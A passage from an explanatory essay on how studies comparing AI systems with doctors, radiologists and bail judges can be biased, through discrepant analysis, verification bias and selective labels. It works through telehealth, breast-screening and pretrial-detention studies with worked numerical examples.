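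Suppose the adjudicator wrongly sides with the AI in a fifth of the doctors' wins and makes no other mistakes. The count becomes 68 to 32 in the AI's favor, and the gap grows to 3.6 points. McNemar's test doesn't detect this bias. Its z rises from 2.0 to 3.6, so the evidence looks stronger. The same bias could also reverse the result. If the doctors were actually ahead by 60 to 40, the adjudicator would put the AI ahead by 52 to 48.

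This is the reason for blinding, which means hiding from adjudicators which decision came from the AI. Blinding removes one reason for their errors to favor one side, though it doesn't make them better at judging sore throats. It's also hard to do well, because AI notes have a recognizable style, and even an adjudicator who can't tell who wrote the notes may prefer the longer, tidier one.

### Doctronic's 500 visits

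Hayat and colleagues studied 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted by text with Doctronic's AI, which wrote a note listing at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note, then saw the patient by video. Afterwards, an OpenAI model compared the AI's main diagnosis with the clinician's, and one physician reviewed the 97 visits where the model found no match.

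| Reviewer's verdict | Visits | Share of reviewed visits | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 | 36.1% | 7.0% |
| Clinician's note better | 9 | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Same diagnosis after all | 36 | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| Impossible to tell | 17 | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Not reviewed | 403 | | 80.6% |

(The paper also reports 405 matching diagnoses, which together with the 97 mismatches makes 502 visits.)

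The 36.1% and 9.3% in the study's abstract apply only to the reviewed visits. Among all patients, the AI's note was better for 7 in 100 and the clinician's for about 2 in 100.

This is discrepant analysis with a weak resolver. Nobody checked whether the matching diagnoses were correct. The 36 visits where the diagnosis was "the same after all" are also an example of the one-way correction that the FDA objects to, because the physician could discover that the model had overlooked a match but not that it had wrongly declared one. The model's instructions were fairly generous, too. When comparing the top four diagnoses, it was supposed to treat "lower back pain" and "sciatica" as consistent. The researchers had people check the model's judgments on randomly selected pairs of notes while developing the instructions, which is some reassurance.

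The paper also describes the study as blinded, but only the model was blinded. It reports that blinding the physician "proved impractical" because the AI's notes were recognizable within a few pairs. The physician was also comparing documents, which puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. Several of their sample notes in the appendix just say "See intake" where the patient's history should be, because the AI had already written it down.

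Two of those samples show how much judgment was involved. In one, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI flagged possible kidney stones or a kidney infection and proposed tests. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and recommended ibuprofen and watching for the infection to return. The reviewer understandably preferred the AI's note.

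The other patient was a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. The AI listed a viral infection as its first diagnosis and strep throat as its third. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, noted tender or swollen glands, and treated the patient for strep. The reviewer rated neither note superior. Neither the AI nor the clinician had a test result, but the clinician's diagnosis looks better supported, so rating the notes equal seems generous to the AI.

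The AI's 35 wins and the clinicians' 9 would be level only if 13 of the AI's wins, more than a third, were reversed. A competent physician is unlikely to make that many mistakes, so the AI's notes were probably better more often than the clinicians'. Nobody followed up the patients, so we don't know whether the AI's diagnoses were also correct more often. The researchers, who all own equity in Doctronic, acknowledge that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy."

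The company has been less careful. On its website, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (Lucks, 2025) calls the 81% match between the AI's and the clinicians' main diagnoses "primary diagnosis accuracy." It also says that the evaluators, including the human physicians, "didn't know which notes came from which source," which the paper contradicts. But it understates the 36.1%, describing these as visits where the AI's reasoning "provided additional insights" that could support the doctor. Further down, the article acknowledges that the study measured agreement and that the doctors had seen the AI's notes.

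None of the 500 visits tested the job Utah has given the system. Deciding whether to renew a blood pressure prescription is quite different from working out why someone has a sore throat.

### How K Health's 1,023 visits became 461

Zeltzer and colleagues ran a considerably better study, at a virtual clinic that Cedars-Sinai operates with the AI company K Health. They started with every acute visit by an adult between June 12 and July 14, 2024, and ended with fewer than half of them:

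| Reason for exclusion | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| | | 1,023 |
| Symptoms outside five chosen groups | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| AI withheld its advice | 133 | 506 |
| Clinician was not a physician | 45 | 461 |

Two of these exclusions favor the AI. The researchers chose the five symptom groups in advance because an earlier analysis had found the AI highly accurate on them. And when the AI is unsure whether the patient needs an emergency department, it withholds its detailed advice and only suggests that the doctor consider one. It did this in about a fifth of the visits with complete records.

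Withholding advice is a sensible feature, and the comparison between the AI and the doctors is fair in that it covers the same 461 visits for both. But the doctors also had to handle the other 133. The result applies to common symptoms on which the AI was confident, and a headline about "urgent care" leaves out both conditions.

In its guidance, the FDA warns laboratories against the similar practice of discarding unclear test results, which is likely to bias a test's performance figures. The agency suggests calculating the figures twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

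Something similar is possible here. Adjudicators preferred the AI in about 96 of the 461 visits and the doctor in about 52, a net advantage of 44. If the AI had also answered in the 133 visits where it withheld an answer, and had matched the doctors there, its lead would fall from about 9 percentage points to about 7. The lead would disappear if the doctors did better than the AI in 44 more of those visits than the AI did better than them, a net deficit in a third of the 133. That could happen in cases the system had marked as uncertain, but it would be a steep drop.

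### What weighting repairs

Unlike Doctronic's researchers, Zeltzer and colleagues checked some of the agreements. Adjudicators graded all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements. Each of the 85 counted about three times in the results (262 ÷ 85 = 3.08), so that together they represented all 262 agreements.

The statistics behind this are sound. Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which a new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90% against an imperfect reference test. They use a perfect test to check 200 specimens from each combination of results, weight each group back to its real size, and get 95.6%. Discrepant analysis would give about 98.6% on the same numbers, because it assumes that both tests are right whenever they agree.

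Because of the weighting, Zeltzer and colleagues can report both how good the decisions were overall and how often each side's decision was better. Overall, 77.1% of the AI's decisions were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the doctors'. The AI's decision was better in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's in 11.3%.

The AI was optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors in about 67%, a lead of about 10 points. By the same grades, the doctors did at least as well as the AI in 79% of visits, and the AI's lead on this measure is 9.5 points. Quoting only the 77.1% makes the AI sound further ahead than it is.

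But weighting mainly fixes how discrepant analysis handles cases where the AI and the doctor made the same decision. Those cases shouldn't affect the gap between them, because both should get the same grade, good or bad. The AI's lead therefore depends almost entirely on how adjudicators graded the 199 disagreements, and that grading has several weaknesses.

Four experienced physicians adjudicated the visits. Two of them graded each visit independently, and a third joined if their grades were far apart. The physicians didn't know which doctor had treated the patient, but they could tell the AI's recommendations from the doctor's because the formats differed. They read transcripts but didn't see the video. K Health paid for the study and its employees helped conduct the adjudication, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation.

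More than half of the disagreements (114 of 199) needed the third adjudicator, which suggests that many were hard to call. The reported agreement between adjudicators looks good (0.756, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance), but it is based on their final grades, which in difficult cases they recorded after discussing the case together.

The AI's lead would disappear if 22 of its 96 wins should have gone to the doctors. That would be an error rate of 23%, with every error favoring the AI. Nothing in the paper suggests that the adjudicators were that biased, but the study's design can't rule it out.

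The grading scale may also have favored the AI, because an optimal decision had to follow clinical guidelines and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its system. In the 111 disagreements where one side did better and at least one side got a poor grade, the most common reasons for preferring the AI were that the doctor had skipped tests or treated without them (22.8% of these cases) and had departed from guidelines (16.3%). Many of these are real faults, such as prescribing antibiotics for a virus. But the study has no follow-up data, so it can't show whether patients would have been better off with the AI's advice.

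### Doctors who may have seen the AI's advice

In both studies, the doctors could read the AI's answer before giving their own. Doctronic sent its note to the clinicians before each visit. At Cedars-Sinai the advice was in the medical record, but physicians had to scroll down to find it, and nobody knows how often they did.

The FDA advises against judging a new test by a procedure that already uses the test's results, because this inflates agreement between the two. Doctronic's agreement figures of 81% for diagnoses and 99.2% for treatment plans are open to this objection, as Hayat and colleagues acknowledge.

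The effect on the AI's lead is harder to predict. When a doctor switches to the AI's answer, the AI loses a win if its answer was right, and the doctor loses one if the doctor's first answer was right.

If doctors made these two kinds of switch as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' experiments (34% and 20% of the time), the AI's 60 wins at the first clinic would fall to about 40, and the doctors' 40 wins to 32. The AI's lead would shrink from 2 points to 0.8 because the doctors would have adopted some of its right answers. But Shi and colleagues' groups were no more accurate when they had seen the model's answers first.

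Zeltzer and colleagues call their result "a conservative estimate of the potential for AI to improve care" because the clinic's software didn't display the advice prominently and they don't know whether physicians used it. This is plausible if the advice improved some physicians' decisions, since the AI's lead over unaided physicians would then be larger than the study found.

If hardly anyone scrolled down, the study compared the AI with unaided doctors, and the doctors' access to the advice doesn't make its estimate of the gap too low or too high. If doctors read the advice and rejected it, the 96 visits where the AI did better include many where good advice had not persuaded the doctor, so displaying it more prominently might achieve little.

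The physicians also had information that the AI lacked, because they spoke to the patient after it had made its recommendations. Some patients changed their story, and some had conditions that a doctor could see on video. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of the AI's reasoning. But a clinic that let this AI override its doctors would be using recommendations made without that information, so a comparison meant to inform that decision should include the AI's disadvantage.

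## Checks that depend on who was flagged: radiology

In the telehealth studies, researchers chose which cases to check. In breast screening, ordinary medical care mostly makes that choice. Doctors confirm a cancer by taking a tissue sample, and they only do so when a scan has already worried someone. When the chance that anyone checks a case depends on the decisions under study, the resulting error is called verification bias. (Discrepant analysis is a deliberate version of it.)

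### Who gets a biopsy

PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening program, shows how few women get as far as a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what happened to 461,818 women:

1. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram separately.
2. If either was suspicious, they discussed the scan with a senior colleague. This happened for 54,337 women, or 11.8%.
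3. If the suspicion remained, the program recalled the woman for more imaging. It recalled 19,330 women, or 4.2%.
4. If the new images also looked suspicious, doctors recommended a biopsy. They did so for 4,824 women, or 1.0%.
5. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 2,881 women, or 0.6%.

About 99% of the women had no biopsy, and some of them probably had cancer. A woman with an undetected cancer may notice a lump before her next screening, or the next mammogram may reveal the cancer. Doctors call a cancer found between a clear screening result and the next screening an interval cancer.

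Suppose an AI flags a scan that both radiologists called normal. If the radiologists dismiss the flag, the patient goes home without a biopsy. The record then shows a false alarm by the AI and a correct decision by the radiologists, unless a cancer turns up later.

### A thousand flags from the AI alone

Imagine 1,000 women whose scans only the AI flagged. Radiologists look at the scans again, recall 100 of the women and find 20 cancers. They dismiss the flags for the other 900, and over the next two years doctors diagnose cancer in 9 of those women.

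| | Women | Cancers known at screening | Cancers known after two years | Share with a known cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Dismissed | 900 | 0 | 9 | 1% |
| All flagged by the AI alone | 1,000 | 20 | 29 | 2.9% |

The 20% figure overstates the accuracy of the AI's flags as a whole, because it applies only to the flags that radiologists found most convincing. If the AI could override the radiologists and recall every woman it flagged, the program should expect to find cancer in 2.9% of them, recalling about 34 women for each cancer instead of 5.

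But treating all 900 dismissed women as healthy understates how often the AI was right. It was right about 29 women, and the screening record counts only 20 of them. The record also overstates the radiologists' accuracy, because it counts all 900 dismissals as correct when 9 were wrong.

The 1% rate among dismissed women in this example is also nearly six times the rate of interval cancers in the control group of a large Swedish trial, discussed below, which was 1.76 per 1,000 women. The flags were therefore informative even where the radiologists rejected them. The same can be true of flags from human readers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study, found higher odds of later cancer among women whose scans a panel had discussed and dismissed than among women whom both readers had cleared.

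Even 2.9% is an estimate. It may be too low, because slow-growing cancers can stay hidden for more than two years. It would be too high if some of the 9 cancers began after the scan, or if the AI had marked a different part of the breast. Marking the wrong place is common. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and found that the AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Ignoring location would raise the AI's apparent detection rate from 35% to 59%. Radiologists who reviewed the same scans knowing that cancer had followed still judged 19 of the 46 to be truly negative.

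### Flags in working clinics

Three recent studies put AI flags in front of radiologists during live screening.

In the UK's GEMINI study, an AI picked out extra scans for senior readers to review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that 20% of the women recalled through this extra review had cancer, close to the center's usual 21.9%. The comparison is fair because both figures cover recalled women, and it suggests that the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the center's others. The 20% doesn't measure how often the AI's flags were right, because it counts only the women who were recalled after the review.

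*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on adding the program Transpara to the usual two readers at a German screening unit. In PRAIM, software from the company Vara showed an alert after a radiologist had called a highly suspicious scan normal, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

| | Extra flags from the AI | Women recalled | Cancers | Share of recalls | Share of flags |
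|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38% | 9.1% |

Different thresholds probably explain much of the variation in the last column. The AI's extra flags covered 12.4% of scans in GEMINI, 5.6% in Lehnen and colleagues' study and 0.9% in PRAIM's AI group. In a simulation of GEMINI, a stricter threshold cut the flags from 1,345 to 896 and missed one of the 11 cancers. PRAIM's alerts also included scans that the other radiologist may have found suspicious, which would make those alerts easier to get right.

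In all three studies, the last column includes only cancers that doctors found after a recall. Lehnen and colleagues counted every woman who had no further examination as free of cancer. By that standard, the two readers and the AI together found 115 of 115 cancers, a sensitivity of 100%. This result was guaranteed because nobody looked for cancer in the women they cleared.

A more realistic estimate of sensitivity is much lower. The same paper cites earlier data from the German program in which screening detected 70% to 72% of cancers. If the two human readers, who found 105 cancers, also caught about 71%, then about 148 of the women had cancer. The 10 additional cancers found with the AI would then raise sensitivity to about 78%, leaving 33 undetected.

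Nine of those 10 cancers were invasive, all of a relatively low-risk type, whereas the 13 that the AI missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive.

In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether these rejections were correct, and leave the question to two to three years of follow-up. They also say the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Of those 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never become dangerous. Finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and a biopsy can't rule it out.

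The AI's misses are just as hard to count. It tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. That count leaves out every cancer the radiologists also missed, so the AI's true error rate could be higher. Radiologists who read tagged scans without the AI viewer found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made radiologists who used the viewer less watchful, but they recalled slightly more of the women with tagged scans, so chance or a different mix of scans could equally explain the gap.

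### Tracing the flags that radiologists overruled

The UK screening study in which an AI replaced the second reader had 39 months of follow-up, which these live studies lack. It used old scans, so the AI's decisions didn't affect anyone's care. Warren and colleagues asked pairs of readers to arbitrate, and these pairs overruled 2,400 of the AI's recalls and were right in 2,307 cases (96%).

Of the 93 cancers they wrongly dismissed, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. A study that used only the original screening results would have counted 13 mistakes instead of 93.

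Some of those 93 were not clear wins for the AI. Experts had mapped the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue in the area the AI had marked had a good reason to dismiss the flag. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis, since further imaging can show more than the marked area, but nobody can know whether it would have.

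Follow-up also removes an advantage that human readers get from the way screening programs record cancers. Before arbitration, the two human readers in this study had a sensitivity of 100% for cancers found at screening, because the program had found those cancers through the readers' own recalls. If only those cancers had counted, no AI could have had a higher sensitivity. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that two of six studies with error rates counted only such cancers.

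Longer follow-up can add many cases. A Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms eventually counted 580 as positive, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*. Screening found 291 of these cancers, 102 were interval cancers, and 187 were found even later. The researchers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), say that AI recalls that first look like false alarms "can ultimately prove clinically relevant."

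*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 UK mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look poor because the cancers counted include some that may have been invisible or absent on the day of the scan.

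The most direct way to learn about flags that radiologists would dismiss is to examine the flagged women anyway. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, that came close to this. An AI rated 1,315 women with negative mammograms as being at high risk of cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not, and followed them for 27 months. They counted a cancer as a failure of early detection if it was an interval cancer, was invasive and larger than 15 millimeters, or had spread to the lymph nodes. There were 26.1 such failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

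Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, so the rate without MRI must have been at least that high, which is about eleven times the rate in the other Swedish trial's control group. The two trials recruited different women, but a gap that large is good evidence that the AI could identify high-risk women whom radiologists had cleared. This AI predicts risk and doesn't replace a reader. The trial tested what an MRI adds for the women it selects, not whether it reads mammograms better than a radiologist.

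### Audits that count only one side's misses

Hospitals can also run an AI over old scans that radiologists called normal and look for missed cancers. This audit is useful for finding errors, but it is one-sided if nobody counts the AI's misses in the same way. The radiologists can't outperform the AI in such a comparison, because it counts only cases they got wrong.

An abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* describes 400 women whose cancer radiologists had found at screening. The researchers ran an AI on those scans and on each woman's scan from the year before, which a radiologist had called negative:

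| Scan | AI located the cancer | Radiologist found the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Year before diagnosis | 158 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| At diagnosis | 355 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

According to the abstract, 39.5% of the women might have benefited from earlier detection. On the earlier scans, the AI outperformed the radiologists in 158 cases and they outperformed it in none. On later scans of the same women, the radiologists did better than the same software in 45 cases and worse in none. Both results follow from how the researchers chose the cases, so neither shows who is better at reading mammograms.

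All 400 women had cancer, so the audit also can't measure false alarms. An AI that marked every scan would score very well on the first row, as long as some of its marks were in the right place.

RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) reports a fuller study. Its headline figure comes from scans that radiologists had read as negative before an interval cancer appeared, but the researchers also tested the AI on 1,000 other patients. The AI failed to locate about 52 of 334 cancers that radiologists had found, and it flagged about 47 of 333 healthy women (14%) whom radiologists had correctly cleared. A screening program that recalled healthy women at that rate would overwhelm its clinics.

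The AI also correctly cleared about 244 of 333 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, another group in which the radiologists were wrong by definition. Using these results to compare the AI with radiologists would require weighting each group by how common it is in screening. Healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear vastly outnumber the rest, so the 14% would matter far more than its place in the study suggests.

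### Comparing whole groups of women

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening, so it did not have to decide who was right about each scan (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI sorted scans by risk, sent them to one or two radiologists, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

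The researchers then counted interval cancers in each group over at least two years. A woman with a lump goes to her doctor whichever group she is in, and whether or not an AI flagged her scan, so cancers are found in the same way in both groups. Random assignment also makes it likely that the groups started with similar numbers of women with cancer, so a difference in interval cancers is due to the screening or to chance.

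AJMC reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, or 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so any increase is probably below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

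Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because sensitivity here counts only known cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 77, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

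If the groups started out alike, many women in the control group probably have undetected cancers like the other 66. Some may become dangerous, in which case the AI group benefited from early detection, but others may never do so. Detecting such cancers raises sensitivity either way. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%.

The expert position paper takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but later screening rounds would be a better test, because the control group's cancer count should catch up if the AI mostly found cancers early.

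MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show whether an AI should override them. For a screening program deciding whether to adopt this arrangement, the trial is still much better evidence than any count of disagreements.

PRAIM also compared whole groups, but radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read scans tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the harder ones. The AI group therefore had a higher share of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis.

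Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. After the researchers weighted the data to balance the radiologists and the AI's tags, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%. The correction goes in the right direction, and a placebo test of the method found almost no effect where there should have been none. But more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment, which random assignment would have made unnecessary.

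A larger trial, called EDITH, has just begun in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way. England screens women every three years, so the last to join may not have their next screening until about 2032.

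### Taking away what the radiologist normally knows

A comparison can also go wrong before anyone makes a decision, if the human has less information than usual. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of that information in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions:

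| | Without patient history | With patient history |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **With AI** | X-ray and AI predictions | X-ray, history and AI predictions |

The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the image. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the patients.

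Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation, which creates verification bias. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the ground truth, so "accuracy" in their results means agreement with that panel.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Rankings of individual readers are unstable, but a share that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, though seeing the patient's history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculate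 that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI.

A study that gives radiologists only the image leaves out the benefit they get from the patient's history. Suppose an AI is right in 92% of cases, and radiologists are right in 90% with the image alone and 93% with the history as well. A study without the history would fairly compare how well each reads images, and it would put the AI 2 points ahead. But if a hospital whose radiologists have the history let the AI override them in every disagreement, its accuracy would fall from 93% to 92%.

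In breast screening, the information the AI lacks is often an earlier mammogram. The GEMINI readers dismissed more than half of the AI's extra flags after looking at older images, which the AI couldn't use. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually less worrying than a new one. But earlier images can also mislead readers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, readers wrongly overruled the AI's recall of 93 women with cancer. Earlier images were available for 75% of these women, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm.

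Treating a panel's labels as the truth causes another problem in contested cases. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labeled. One task was to spot devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Where all five agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98 on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, and the models scored about 0.76. Where the panel split three to two, the models still scored about 0.76, but the radiologists fell to 0.72. A study limited to these split cases would put the AI slightly ahead, even though one changed vote would have reversed any of the labels used for scoring.

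## Outcomes that the human decision hides: bail

When a radiologist wrongly dismisses a suspicious scan, the cancer often turns up within a few years. But if a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody will ever know whether that person would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

Bail judges in the United States decide, soon after an arrest, whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many see a score from an algorithm that predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. The algorithm recommends releasing people with low scores and detaining people with high ones, and the judge can override it.

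### Disagreements without an outcome

| Judge | Algorithm | Does anyone learn how the defendant behaves on release? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Would release | Yes |
| Releases | Would detain | Yes |
| Detains | Would release | No |
| Detains | Would detain | No |

When a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, court records later show whether the release was a mistake. They cannot show whether it was a mistake to detain someone the algorithm would have released, because that person stayed in jail.

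Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that they observe only after a particular decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls from consulting work that lenders have the same problem with loans they refuse.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 800. They agree on releasing 700 people, and 84 of them commit misconduct. The judge also releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 30 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would instead have released 100 people whom the judge detained.

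In the disagreements with a known outcome, the judge was right 70 times out of 100. That sounds like a clear win for the judge, but most defendants behave well on release, even fairly risky ones, so whoever favors release will usually win these cases. The comparison really depends on how many of the 100 people the judge detained would have committed misconduct:

| Would have committed misconduct, of the 100 detained | Judge's misconduct rate | Algorithm's misconduct rate | Algorithm's win rate on all 200 disagreements |
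|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 10.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 60% |
| 30 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 50% |
| 50 | 14.3% | 16.8% | 40% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 23.0% | 15% |

The court's records would be identical in every row.

### Why similar scores don't fill the gap

A researcher might take the shortcut of assuming that the people the judge detained would have behaved like the people with similar scores whom the judge released. In the example, 12% of the 700 people whom both would release committed misconduct. The researcher would then put the algorithm's misconduct rate at 12% and conclude that the judge, at 14.3%, did 2.3 percentage points worse.

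But the judge may have detained those 100 people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025, give a formula for the resulting error. Let Y be 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct if released and 0 for anyone else, and let s be the cutoff score at which the algorithm releases as many people as the judge. E[Y | …] means the average of Y, and so the misconduct rate, among the people described after the bar. In slightly simplified notation:

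> apparent gap = (judge's rate − algorithm's true rate) + selection bias
>
> selection bias = E[Y | score ≤ s] − E[Y | score ≤ s, released]

The selection bias is the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would release, minus the rate among those of them whom judges released. If 50 of the 100 whom judges detained would have committed misconduct, the bias is 16.8% − 12% = 4.8 percentage points. This makes the judge appear 2.3 points worse than the algorithm when the judge is actually 2.5 points better.

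The bias can also favor the judge. If only 5 of the 100 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's true rate is 11.1%, and the shortcut shrinks its lead from 3.1 points to 2.3. The shortcut is safe only if judges' decisions about people with low scores are unrelated to those people's actual risk. Judges who override algorithms usually say they know something the score leaves out. Using the shortcut means assuming they don't, which is what the study is supposed to test.

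### Learning from lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial way around the problem. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and those people's behavior after release is on record.

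An invented example shows how comparing lenient and strict judges helps. Suppose each group handled 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges released 900, of whom 150 committed misconduct, and the strict judges released 800, of whom 120 did. Now suppose the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judges released, and 45 of those 100 had committed misconduct. Detaining them would have left 800 people on release, of whom 105 committed misconduct. That is 15 fewer than among the 800 the strict judges released, so the algorithm chose better whom to detain. No outcome is missing, because the algorithm chose only among people the lenient judges had released.

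The comparison only tests an algorithm that adds detentions to those the lenient judges already made, so the algorithm benefits from whatever those judges knew about the 100 people they detained. It can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even lenient judges detain.

Kleinberg and colleagues' headline figures come from one policy simulation, in which the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. An algorithm that jails far fewer people has to release some whom the judges jailed, so the simulation must estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

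Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may have goals beyond the one the algorithm predicts. A judge may care most about violent crime and accept several missed court dates to prevent one assault. That judge would look inaccurate if scored on all misconduct together. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. These results address the goals they could measure, but a judge might also have goals they couldn't, such as keeping a parent at home with young children.

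### Sixty-two judges who could see the score

Kleinberg and colleagues showed what might happen if an algorithm replaced judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice, which is closer to the choice many courts now face.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and prior arrests. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, overriding it in 18% of cases overall. By these figures, roughly half of the overrides were detentions, which have no outcome to check.

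The judges also varied in strictness, releasing anywhere from just over 70% of defendants to more than 95%. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's cutoff for each judge so that it released the same share of defendants as the judge did. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does then gets the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict the judge is. Any remaining gap comes from differences in how the two rank defendants.

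To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, they needed to know how everyone below a given cutoff would behave on release, including the people whom judges detained. They estimated this as follows:

1. Take all the defendants whose scores fall at or below the cutoff.
2. For each judge, work out what share of these defendants the judge released, and how many of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph, with the share released along the bottom and the misconduct rate up the side, and fit a straight line.
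4. Read off the line at 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate for an imaginary judge who released the whole group.
5. Repeat for other cutoffs, to cover the range of judges' release rates.

The method works because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges' groups of defendants should be similar. At the cutoff the algorithm used, which releases just over 80% of defendants, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%, compared with 14.7% for all defendants.

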